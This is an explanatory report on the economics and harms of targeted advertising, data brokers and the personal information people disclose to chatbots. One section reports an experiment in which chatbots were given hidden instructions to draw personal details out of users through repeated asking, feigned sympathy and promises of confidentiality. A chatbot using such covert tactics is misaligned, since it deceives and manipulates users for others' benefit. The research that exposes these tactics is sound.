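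To correct for this, the researchers used the visitor's browser, device, location and other details to estimate how likely each view was to have a cookie. They then gave more weight to unusual cases, such as Safari visits with a cookie and Chrome visits without one, to make the two groups more alike. After this adjustment, the publisher earned $1.02 per thousand views with a cookie and $0.93 without, a difference of about 9%. A second version used logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very expensive ads, and produced the paper's headline figure of 4%.

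Google's own experiment, reported in *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019), gave a very different answer. From May to August 2019, Google switched off personalised ads for a small, randomly chosen group of users. Average revenue from these users was 52% lower at the 500 largest publishers, and 62% lower at the news publishers among them. Google makes money from personalised ads, so it had an interest in the result. But choosing users at random is an advantage because it avoids comparing Safari users with Chrome users.

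Ravichandran and Korula suggest that the 4% figure was low partly because it came from a single publisher. They also point out that a cookie can affect some of the things a researcher adjusts for. For example, Marotta and colleagues adjusted for features of the advertiser that won each auction. If a cookie raises revenue by attracting a pram maker that pays more than a general retailer, this adjustment could hide part of the gain.

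A newer experiment, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designed with Google, randomly selected Chrome users to keep third-party cookies, lose them, or lose them but have Google's Privacy Sandbox tools instead. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, outside researchers Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi analysed more than 200 million ad views across over 5,000 publishers. Removing cookies cut publishers' revenue by 29.1%, according to MediaCat's *Study: Google's Sandbox won't save publisher profits*.

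The Sandbox recovered only about 4% of that loss, Kobayashi said in Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. He attributed this partly to low adoption and slower-loading ads. The CMA found a similar result, with revenue per view around 30% lower without third-party cookies even when the Sandbox was available, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results* (2025). A loss of about 30% is better supported than either 4% or 52% as an estimate of the immediate effect of removing cookies for some users.

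The loss could be smaller if everyone's cookies disappeared than in an experiment that affects only some users, because advertisers in the experiment can move their money to the rest. Without cookies anywhere, they might put some of that money back into contextual ads. They might also move it to search ads or to Meta, which would leave publishers worse off. The CMA's *Summary of testing of Google Privacy Sandbox proposals* discusses these displacement effects, and Ravichandran and Korula say they did not measure them.

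Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues*. Apple began blocking third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. The researchers took 100,000 random ad views a month from early 2020 to late 2021 and compared iPhones with Android phones. Revenue per view on iPhones fell and then recovered. It rose for a time on desktop computers, where most people could still be tracked, which is consistent with advertisers moving their money there. Some of that money may also have gone to Android phones, which would have made the drop on iPhones look larger. The researchers couldn't measure publishers' total revenue.

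The recovery doesn't show that publishers can manage without tracking. Kircher and colleagues think the ad industry found other ways to track iPhone users, in which case Apple's change may have done little for privacy. They contrast Apple's change with the end of targeted advertising to children on YouTube, where advertisers couldn't switch to an unprotected group or easily replace the lost data. An earlier study by Kircher and Foerderer found that the supply of children's videos then fell considerably. This finding better supports the claim that targeted ads pay for free content, though children's videos on one platform may not be a good guide to newspapers.

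Some of the most dramatic claims about the value of cookies use the price the advertiser pays, which includes fees for companies between the advertiser and the publisher. One article that Marotta and colleagues quote said an ad without a third-party cookie sold for 2% of the price of the same ad with one. Without a cookie, an advertiser may no longer pay for services such as sorting people into segments, so its costs can fall by more than the publisher's income does.

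### What tracking is worth to advertisers

Advertisers care about how much it costs to win a customer they wouldn't otherwise have had. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured this cost on Meta. Offsite data are records of what people do on other companies' sites and apps, such as a purchase that a shop's pixel reports to Meta.

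In live campaigns that used offsite data, the researchers randomly prevented some users from seeing the ads. If 12 in 10,000 people buy when they can see an ad and 10 in 10,000 buy when they can't, the ad has brought in two new customers per 10,000 people, not 12. For a small part of each campaign's traffic, the researchers switched to data from Meta's own services and again prevented some users from seeing the ads. This let them compare the cost of a new customer with and without offsite data, and avoided the main weakness of "last touch".

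With offsite data, the median cost of an additional customer was $38.16. Wernerfelt and colleagues calculated that the median loss in effectiveness would raise this by 31%, to $49.93. At that price, the same budget would bring in about 24% fewer new customers. The loss would hurt small advertisers disproportionately, which supports the industry's argument that tracking helps small firms compete.

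Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the study. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings. The 31% isn't directly comparable to the 29.1% that publishers lost in the Chrome experiment, because the first is a rise in the cost of gaining a customer and the second is a fall in revenue per view. The 31% also doesn't measure the full value of targeting, because even without offsite data, Meta could still choose ads using what people did on Facebook and Instagram.

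## What harm has been traced to sold and targeted data

Platforms can count the extra customers that tracking brings in, which lets advertisers put a price on it, but nobody keeps a similar count of the people whom the same data hurts. In a few documented cases, evidence ties a known person's loss of money, safety or a job to data that somebody sold. More often, researchers have measured a risk, showing that a practice makes a bad outcome more likely across a large group but not which members it affected. Many people also object to companies recording and selling where someone sleeps or worships, even if nothing bad follows.

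### Home addresses and physical danger

In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state representative, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife. Federal prosecutors charged Vance Boelter with the attacks. Investigators found notebooks that named about 45 state and federal officials and gave Hortman's home address beside her name. One notebook listed 11 people-search sites, including Spokeo, Whitepages and Intelius. Experts told The Record that this was the strongest evidence yet tying a data broker to the murder of a public official.

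The notebook is good evidence that the accused man meant to use brokers' data, but weaker evidence that the attacks depended on it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, wrote that court documents show he used people-search sites to find the lawmakers' addresses, but a list of sites doesn't prove that he searched them or found the addresses there. 404 Media noted in *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* that Hortman's address was also on her campaign website, and the Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear where he had looked.

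In 1999, a New Hampshire man who had been stalking Amy Boyer paid Docusearch, an online broker, for her Social Security number and workplace. A subcontractor got the workplace by phoning Boyer under a pretext. The man then went there and killed her.

Stalkers found addresses before people-search sites existed. The man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer in 1989 hired a private investigator, who got her address from California's motor vehicle records. The sites have made this easier, since a search now takes a few minutes and costs little or nothing. Individual cases can't show how many attacks this has made possible.

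### Lists sold to fraudsters

The best-documented financial harm involves mail fraud. Epsilon, one of the world's largest marketing companies, and KBM Group, another marketing company, both acknowledged selling lists of consumers to people running fraudulent sweepstakes and astrology mailings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recognizes World Elder Abuse Awareness Day*.

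Epsilon admitted selling data on more than 30 million consumers to people running deceptive schemes between 2008 and 2017, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Some of the data came from charities and other legitimate clients. Some came from clients who were fraudsters, so a person who had answered one fake letter could end up on the mailing list for another.

In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims, to resolve a criminal charge, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. More than 200,000 people have received $122 million of the victims' money, about $600 each on average. Courts later convicted a former senior vice president and a former sales manager of the company, according to the department's *Former Senior Executive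 and Former Sales Manager Convicted*.

The link between the data and the harm is about as strong as it could be, because the seller admitted the sales and the government found the people who had lost money. The case also shows why a broker's checks on its buyers matter. Reviewing a sample letter, as one broker did with Kim, might have stopped a sweepstakes fraud if the fraudster had submitted an honest sample.

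The evidence of harm from online tracking is statistical. Since 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. Bo Bian and colleagues found that this change substantially reduced fraud complaints to US agencies, as described in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026). This suggests that tracking carries a measurable risk of fraud, although the researchers counted complaints, and many victims never complain.

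### Location trails

Phone location data can lead to someone losing their job even if it contains no names. In 2021 a senior official of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned after the Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially available app data and worked out which phone was his. The data showed that the phone had used a gay dating app. The harm can be traced directly to the app data because the Pillar described how it had used the data.

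The FTC found it harder to show that one broker's sales had injured anyone. In August 2022 it sued Kochava, an Idaho company, for selling precise locations from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, which could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. The FTC also alleged that Kochava linked locations to names, home addresses and phone numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

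The FTC argued that buyers could use the data to identify and harm people, and that the loss of privacy was itself an injury. Judge Lynn Winmill dismissed the case in May 2023 but let the FTC try again. His later *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) summarises that ruling. He accepted that both arguments could work in law, but found that the FTC had not alleged a "significant risk" that buyers would harm anyone, and that the loss of privacy it described was not severe enough.

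The FTC filed a more detailed complaint, and in February 2024 Winmill allowed the case to continue. According to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Kochava, Inc.*, the new complaint included examples of people using location data to target others, but none of the examples relied on Kochava's data. They showed that such data can be used to harm people, but didn't identify anyone harmed by Kochava's sales.

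The FTC and Kochava announced a settlement on 4 May 2026, and the stipulated order appeared on the court's docket on 25 June. The order bars Kochava and the subsidiary that took over its broker business from selling data about sensitive places without people's express consent, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The settlement therefore did not determine whether the sales had injured anyone.

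Critics thought Judge Winmill had already gone too far. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to treating a loss of privacy as an injury when no stalking, discrimination or job loss has followed. Its *Redefining Privacy Harms Would Unleash a Flood of Litigation* (2024) warned that the FTC could then act against a company over any invasion of privacy. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, a legal critique, disputes another step in the rulings. The law requires an injury that hasn't happened yet to be "likely", but Winmill treated a "significant risk" as enough. For example, a one-in-fifty chance of being stalked is a significant risk, even though stalking isn't likely.

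People rarely learn that a broker has sold their data, so they can't connect the sale to a threat or a rejection months later. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection, and the Future of Online Advertising*, Acquisti similarly describes the harms of data collection as diffuse and slow to surface. A rule that demands a traceable victim would miss many real injuries, though the difficulty of tracing them also means that nobody can say how many there are.

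The FTC reached earlier settlements with two other location brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, and made both final in January 2025. It alleged that Gravy had sold inferences about people's health, politics and religion based on the places they visited. It accused Mobilewalla of keeping data from ad auctions it lost. Mobilewalla had also analysed data from the phones of people who joined protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

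That same month, a hacker published a sample of data stolen from Gravy. It contained tens of millions of location points, some from phones at the White House and on military bases. A ban on selling sensitive data can't retrieve copies that have already leaked. The breach exposed people's movements, but the leaked location points don't show who later used them or why.

Government agencies have also bought data from brokers. Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy, sold phone-location data to US immigration and border authorities. Police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar records from brokers without one. Sales continued after the FTC's cases, since brokers still reported selling data to the federal government in California's latest disclosures. The main objection is that the government can buy data it would otherwise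 have to ask a judge for, which applies even when an agency uses the data as intended, such as to catch a smuggler.

### Job and housing ads that miss some groups

A timber company can ask Facebook to show a job ad to every adult in a state and still reach mostly white men. The company chooses who may see the ad, and Facebook then picks which of those people see it, a step called ad delivery.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads competing for each view:

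**total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose the timber company bids $1 per click, and Meta predicts that 3 in 100 men and 2 in 100 women would click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth three cents when shown to a man and two cents when shown to a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 2.5 cents, the timber company's ad is shown only to men, even though the difference in predicted interest is small and nobody asked Facebook to exclude women.

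For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to test whether different ads reach different audiences when their targeting is identical. In the most extreme cases, ads for timber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black.

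The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% men when its budget was very low and under 45% men when its budget was high. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach because more advertisers want to reach them, so an advertiser with little money loses the auctions to show them ads.

At least part of the skew came from Facebook's own automatic predictions, rather than from men clicking on the ads and Facebook responding by showing them to more men. Ali and colleagues tested this by making stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the male and female pictures to different audiences, though users couldn't tell them apart.

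In 2021 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested ads for two delivery jobs with similar requirements, one at Domino's and one at Instacart, which had a higher share of women drivers. Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women, while LinkedIn showed no such skew. The test addressed the defence that an ad should go to people who are qualified for the job or want it. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), the same researchers compared how Meta delivered ads for public universities and for-profit colleges, and found that it showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users.

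In 2022 Meta settled a US government case over housing ads by agreeing to correct imbalances in the ads' audiences during delivery. Its Variance Reduction System compares an ad's audience with the people eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. If men account for half the eligible views but 40% of the actual ones, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance between men and women below 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and ZIP codes, the target is 81% of those ads.

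Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's system. The system reduced variance, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a given budget reached fewer people. The settlement also counts views rather than people, so Meta could improve a job ad's figures by showing it twice to the same women, or by showing it to fewer men, without reaching any more women. When the researchers instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, the ads reached more people in every group than under Meta's system, and at a lower cost.

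These audits are strong evidence that ad delivery can skew who hears about a job or a home, because the researchers controlled the targeting themselves. As Ali and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show how ads in general are delivered. They also can't identify a particular woman who would have got a timber job if she had seen the ad. They measure a risk of harm across a group of people who don't know which ads they missed.

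### Higher prices and worse sellers

Targeted ads may lead people to worse deals than they would find by searching. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, asked 487 people to visit websites that often show behavioural ads and to send in links to products from the ads they saw. The researchers then searched online for competing products. Some days later, they showed each participant the advertised products, the competing ones and some chosen at random.

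In the first experiment, people were more interested in buying the advertised products than random ones, but the advertisers tended to be lower-quality sellers than those in the search results, and their prices for identical products were higher. In a second experiment a year later, the advertisers were again worse and their prices higher. According to Jiang's *Discussion “Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare”*, the average price gap was 8.5% in the first experiment and 25% in the second.

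The second experiment also weakens the claim that targeted ads save people the trouble of searching. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, a 2024 presentation of the research, reports that the ads' advantage in relevance over random products disappeared after accounting for whether participants had already searched for the product. An ad for a pram is relevant to a woman who has already been comparing prams, but it may not tell her anything new.

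Neither experiment proves that targeting caused the higher prices, because both compared ads with search results, and small shops may charge more wherever they advertise. A fairer test would compare behavioural ads with contextual ones. The participants also used Chrome on desktop computers, so the results may not apply to phones or social media. However, a field experiment on actual purchases also suggests that online ads can leave buyers worse off. In that study, by Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti and described by Moradi and colleagues, people who installed an ad blocker regretted fewer purchases, and people who removed theirs became less satisfied with what they had recently bought.

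Shops can also use personal data to set prices, which the FTC calls surveillance pricing. In 2024 the agency ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to explain how these work. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such tools could draw on a person's location, browsing history and mouse movements. In one hypothetical example, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of her search results.

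The FTC found that tools for setting personal prices existed and had buyers, but it did not establish how much extra anyone had paid. A 2018 European Commission study of online shops found few personalised prices. Where prices differed, the median difference was under 1.6%. That result is old, and shops have better tools now, but the public evidence that companies can set personal prices is still much stronger than the evidence that they often do.

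### What people get in return

The advertising industry's main argument is still that targeted ads pay for free content. *Benefits of Tailored Advertising*, from the NAI, a trade group for ad companies, credits these ads with keeping most sites and apps free. Implement Consulting Group's *Personal Touch* (2025), which Google commissioned, valued personalised ads at €100 billion to the European Union's economy. Both organisations had a reason to report large benefits, but independent studies have also found losses when tracking becomes harder.

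Some of the clearest losses after targeting and tracking were limited were in services for children. Children's videos on YouTube declined after targeted advertising on them ended. Of the channels that had made both children's and other videos, 42% stopped making children's videos, according to a study that Moradi and colleagues review. Another study found that Android games for children received fewer updates after Google restricted tracking in them.

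The evidence for other services is less clear. It shows a real threat to free services in some markets but doesn't support a general collapse. The number of new Android apps fell by 47% after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. About a third of existing apps also disappeared, though many of them had few users and hadn't been updated for a long time. The number of iPhone apps fell after Apple introduced its tracking prompt but later rose above its earlier level. A long-running comparison of news and media sites found no significant effect of the EU law on how much European sites published.

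Small firms have a stronger case for targeted ads. Large, well-known shops dominate search results, and Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that targeted ads more often introduced people to smaller sellers they didn't know. Small advertisers also had more to lose in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment on Meta. Aridor and colleagues found that after Apple's change, revenue was 39% lower at the online sellers most dependent on Meta. They described this as missed growth, not a fall in existing sales, and other firms avoided a loss by moving their ads elsewhere.

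Moradi and colleagues doubt that sellers as a whole gain so much. Each shop may have to buy targeted ads because its competitors do, even if all of them would be better off spending less. They cite one field experiment by Frick, Belo and Telang in which the ad platform generated 4.35% of a merchant's profit but charged the merchant 8.12% of that profit. But even if competition uses up the gains for most sellers, a new shop may still need ads to find its first customers.

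The largest experiment on how ads affect users comes from Facebook, which has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month. They used 53,083 people's answers to estimate the payment at which half of users would agree.

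The amount demanded to leave Facebook was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If ads made Facebook much less pleasant, the first group should have demanded clearly more. People who saw ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because the ads annoyed them or because they had followed an ad to a shop.

Four of the seven researchers worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the study. The results also don't rule out that ads make Facebook worth up to about $3 a month less to a typical user. That is a tenth of what users thought Facebook was worth, but close to the $3.18 a month that Facebook earned per user worldwide in early 2022. It earned about $16 per user in the United States and Canada.

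Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they compared ads with no ads, and didn't vary how much personal data Facebook used to choose them. Their result is good evidence that most people don't much mind the ads in their feeds, but it provides little evidence about harms that users can't see. For example, a woman who never saw the timber company's job ad has no reason to value Facebook any less.

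## What conversations reveal that browsing does not

One person's browsing, searches and chats can all point to the same plan, but they don't reveal equally much about it.

### Three records of one decision

Suppose a payroll manager is thinking of leaving his job. An ad network has logged two weeks of his browsing. A search engine has one query from him, "how much savings to quit job with nothing lined up". An assistant has a chat with ten messages from him and ten replies. He began by asking for help with a resignation letter. The assistant asked when he planned to leave, and his answers grew longer from there.

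In the table, "observed" marks an action the company recorded, "stated" marks something he wrote, and "inferred" marks a conclusion somebody could draw.

| | Browsing log | Search query | Ten-turn chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Observed: nine visits to a jobs site, one to a page on notice periods, one to an article on burnout | Observed: one query at 11 p.m. | Observed: ten messages between 1 and 2 a.m. |
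| Goal | Inferred: a new job | Stated: to quit without a new job | Stated: to quit and retrain as an electrician |
| Budget | Missing | Inferred: some savings | Stated: $14,000 saved, rent of $1,900 a month |
| Deadline | Inferred: fairly soon | Missing | Stated: the end of March, after his bonus |
| Reasons | Inferred: burnout | Missing | Stated: a new manager shouts at him |
| Doubts | Missing | Inferred: worry about money | Stated: at 46 he may be too old to retrain |
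| State of mind | Inferred: stress | Inferred: perhaps anxiety | Stated: he sleeps four hours a night. Inferred: possible depression |

The browsing log could just as easily belong to a personnel officer writing a leaflet about notice periods. The query is harder to misread, but it contains no date, amount or reason. The chat contains several intent signals, or evidence of what a person wants to do or buy. A college that trains electricians, a lender or a company that sells sleeping pills could use them. The chat also contains a complaint about the user's manager, who may never have used the assistant.

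A fact stated in a chat can still be false, since the payroll manager might be exaggerating, asking for a friend or writing a short story. A shop's purchase record is better evidence that he bought work boots than his mentioning them. Many chats also reveal much less than this one. If he had asked only for a template letter, his browsing log would have revealed more than the chat.

### What people tell chatbots

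ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot let users create a public link to a chat, and search engines and web archives picked up many of these links. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 shared chats they collected in August 2025. They used fixed patterns to find details such as email addresses, then a language model to find private details in ordinary sentences. About 8.1% of the chats contained at least one such detail. Locations made up 39% of the disclosures, while names, jobs and similar details made up 25% and health less than 4%.

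The 8.1% figure is rough. Three privacy experts checked 200 of the chats and agreed with the software on 77.5% of them. The software missed 31 of the 100 chats they judged to contain private data and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 they judged harmless. Those error rates can't hold for the whole collection, because software that flagged 14% of harmless chats would have flagged well over 8% of all chats. The software also reported locations about twice as often as the experts did.

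Longer chats contained more private data. Of the 2,036 chats too long for the software to read in one piece, 20% contained some. This is partly expected, since a longer chat has more room for private details. More surprisingly, in the 407 long chats with private data, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the user's messages, compared with 12% to 15% in each earlier quarter.

Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may become less careful as a conversation deepens, much as they open up to a new friend. They acknowledge that the task could produce the same pattern. The payroll manager might first ask how resignation letters work, and give his name, employer and leaving date only when he wants a finished letter. A CV pasted into the last message could also add several disclosures at once. The finding is good evidence that the end of a long chat tends to reveal the most, but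 it doesn't establish that growing trust is the reason.

Shared chats are an imperfect guide to private ones, because people chose to create the links. The researchers regard their result as a lower bound, since most people wouldn't publish their most private conversations. They also didn't count religion, political opinions or sexual orientation as separate categories, and they didn't analyse uploaded files, although they found CVs and medical prescriptions in manual checks. This suggests that private chats contain more personal information, but shared chats can't show how much more.

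Complete chat histories are a better guide to what people disclose. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to share everything they had ever typed into ChatGPT. A language model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Work and education made up a quarter of these disclosures, lifestyle and habits 19%, and mood and personality 12%.

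The 34.5% counts messages instead of whole chats and uses a much broader definition of personal information, so it doesn't show that private chats are four times as revealing as shared ones. The model was instructed to assume that a question was about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise, so it could count a question about notice periods that the payroll manager asked for a colleague as personal information. The donors also knew that researchers would use their histories, and people with the most embarrassing ones may have declined to take part.

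In surveys, people also report sharing sensitive information with chatbots. Zufferey, Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues, in *AI is from the devil*, surveyed 422 people, including 138 who used online chatbots but didn't run one on their own computer. Of this group, about 61% had shared information about their physical health, 46% about their mental health and 38% about their wealth. Only 8% had ever shared a password or other account credentials.

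In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 British chatbot users what they would disclose if it were relevant to their task. Some 93% were not at all willing to give their banking details, compared with 21% for their medical history and 28% for their budget and purchases. People seem to guard details useful to thieves more closely than details useful to advertisers.

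Malki and colleagues asked the British users about a company that sells insights from a sick person's chats to advertisers, who then show that person ads for remedies. About 92% thought this was possible, but only 39% had heard of it before, and about half rated their concern at four or five out of five. Just 27% had protected themselves by removing sensitive information from their messages, and 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats.

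People disclose so much partly because details improve the answers. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. One liked that the replies felt "more catered to what's going on with my body". The interviewees thought chatbots were riskier for privacy than search engines, mainly because chatbots collect so much. Most accepted the risk anyway, except when they asked about abortion. Eighteen interviews can't establish how common this trade-off is, but they help explain why people who worry about privacy keep sharing.

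### When a chatbot asks for more

An assistant can also influence how much people tell it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different hidden instructions. An ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect personal details. A direct one asked for them at every turn, and a helpful one answered the user's question before asking. A sympathetic one also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

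People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. The direct and helpful chatbots collected the most, in similar amounts. The sympathetic one collected less, but still much more than the ordinary one, and people trusted the two about equally. People also seem to have given the sympathetic chatbot more honest answers. Of the 40 people the researchers confirmed had given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot and four to the sympathetic one.

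Zhan and colleagues also tried a plain form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people filled in any of it, whereas more than 90% gave personal details to the chatbots designed to collect them. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a chatbot can ask again after a refusal and a form can't, but that is also an advantage of conversation for anyone who wants data.

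The experiment shows what a company could do, not that ChatGPT or Gemini does it. The ordinary chatbot's result even counts against the idea that people reveal personal information to any chatbot. But the participants were paid and had no pressing problem, while the payroll manager wants help and has a reason to answer. His answer to a question such as "When do you plan to leave?" improves his letter and also produces an intent signal, whatever the company's motive for asking.

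### What a model can work out from the rest

What people write can reveal their age or country even if they never mention either. According to Zaman and Garimella's summary, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that language models could infer personal attributes from people's public Reddit posts with high accuracy.

Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people. They first used a language model, Llama 3.3, to remove messages in which people described their own age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role. They then used the same model to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The table compares the share of people the model classified correctly, calculated from the paper's results for each group, with the share it would have classified correctly by always choosing the largest group.

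| What the model guessed | Always naming the largest group | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% |

The model's results for country were strong, partly because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which made them easier to identify. Its guesses for gender and age were only about ten points better than always naming the largest group. Any self-descriptions the model missed when filtering were also still in the chats when it guessed. The test shows that deleting obvious personal statements doesn't make a chat history anonymous, but not that a model can reliably profile everyone.

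The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men. When Nigerians and Pakistanis wrote fluent English or had technical skills, it often placed them in the United States or Britain, and it identified only 53% of Pakistanis correctly. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group, partly because it associated new technology with youth. An advertiser that relied on such guesses could exclude a 50-year-old woman who writes software from the audience for products she wants.

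Search engines could have made many of the same guesses. In India, 212 donors also handed over their Google and YouTube histories, so the researchers could compare several records of the same person. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly puts people into it.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
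|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting, and searches were better for gender, religion and income. Many of the gaps are small, and with 212 people, only 38 of them women, some could be due to chance. Chats are about as revealing as searches for broad facts like these, which brokers already sell. The researchers didn't test whether a model could recover someone's reasons, plans or doubts, which is where the payroll manager's chat differs most from his query.

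### What memory adds

In January the payroll manager asks an assistant to plan a budget around his $14,000 in savings. In February he asks why he can't sleep, and in March he wants a cheap laptop. The March chat alone reveals only that he needs a laptop. But an assistant with memory, which keeps information from earlier chats and uses it in later ones, can connect that request to his savings, his insomnia and his plan to retrain.

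This works like a broker's profile but is much easier to build, because the assistant's company already has all of these facts under one login and doesn't need to match identifiers.

The donated histories suggest that such a profile would keep growing. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52% of the messages with personal information, so people disclosed it at a fairly steady rate. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of the history, which would be 50 messages for someone who had sent 1,000. For age, it typically took 70% of the history. These figures come from complete histories, but an assistant's memory may keep only selected facts.

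Memory can also preserve mistakes. If the payroll manager decides in April to stay, an assistant may still treat him as a future electrician. If his wife uses the same account, her questions may become part of his profile. Memory can even carry a private detail into a chat where nobody typed it. Mollaeefar and colleagues checked some shared chats by hand and found details that the chatbot had brought up from an earlier conversation.

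Memory is separate from training, in which a company uses chats to improve its model. People are often unsure what they can undo. In the British survey, 36% believed that opting out of training would erase what a model had already learned from their chats, but opting out normally affects only future training.

### How much a conversation is worth to advertisers

Eric Seufert, a digital advertising analyst, argues in Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* that chatbots combine the strengths of search engines and social media. A search query reveals what someone wants at that moment, but it limits which ads make sense beside it. A social media feed can show an ad for almost anything, because the platform chooses ads based on what it knows about the person. A chatbot can choose ads either way. If the payroll manager asks about electrician's courses,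 it can show an ad for a college. If he asks for help with a poem, it can use other data about him, such as what he looked at in an advertiser's shop, or show no ad.

Seufert also thinks a conversation can turn a vague question into a commercial one. Someone who asks how to get around Disney World without a car hasn't asked to buy anything. A chatbot can ask where they will stay, for how long and whether they are bringing children, and by the end they may need a hotel and a shuttle. He therefore thinks advertisers should value the whole session, not just the opening question.

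One objection is that most chats have no commercial purpose. In the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, 59% of the people who used only online chatbots created content with them, 49% got help with language and 26% got help with programming. These are shares of people, not chats, but they suggest that people often use chatbots without wanting to buy anything. Seufert concedes that the share of opening questions with obvious commercial intent may stay limited, and he gives no figure for how many of the other conversations become commercial later.

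His fallback doesn't fully answer the objection. If ChatGPT shows the payroll manager an ad for boots beside his poem because he looked at boots in an online shop, the poem played no part in choosing the ad, and Facebook could have shown him the same one. A company might make money from such chats this way, but that isn't evidence that the chats are especially valuable to advertisers.

Ad revenue so far doesn't show how much chats are worth to advertisers. Mobile Dev Memo reports that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in $1 billion a year about 200 days after they began. That is fast growth, but it comes to less than $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, while Facebook was earning about $38 a year per user in early 2022. Seufert sees the gap as room to grow, since ads were still new and hadn't reached every country or every subscriber. The gap could also mean that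 most chats are worth little to advertisers.

The facts in a chat matter more for privacy than its commercial purpose. The payroll manager asked for a letter and wasn't shopping, but a recruiter, a college and a lender could each use what he wrote. All three could use details about work and education, the largest category of disclosures in the donated histories. If a company keeps a chat that earns it no money now, it may still be able to use something in it later.

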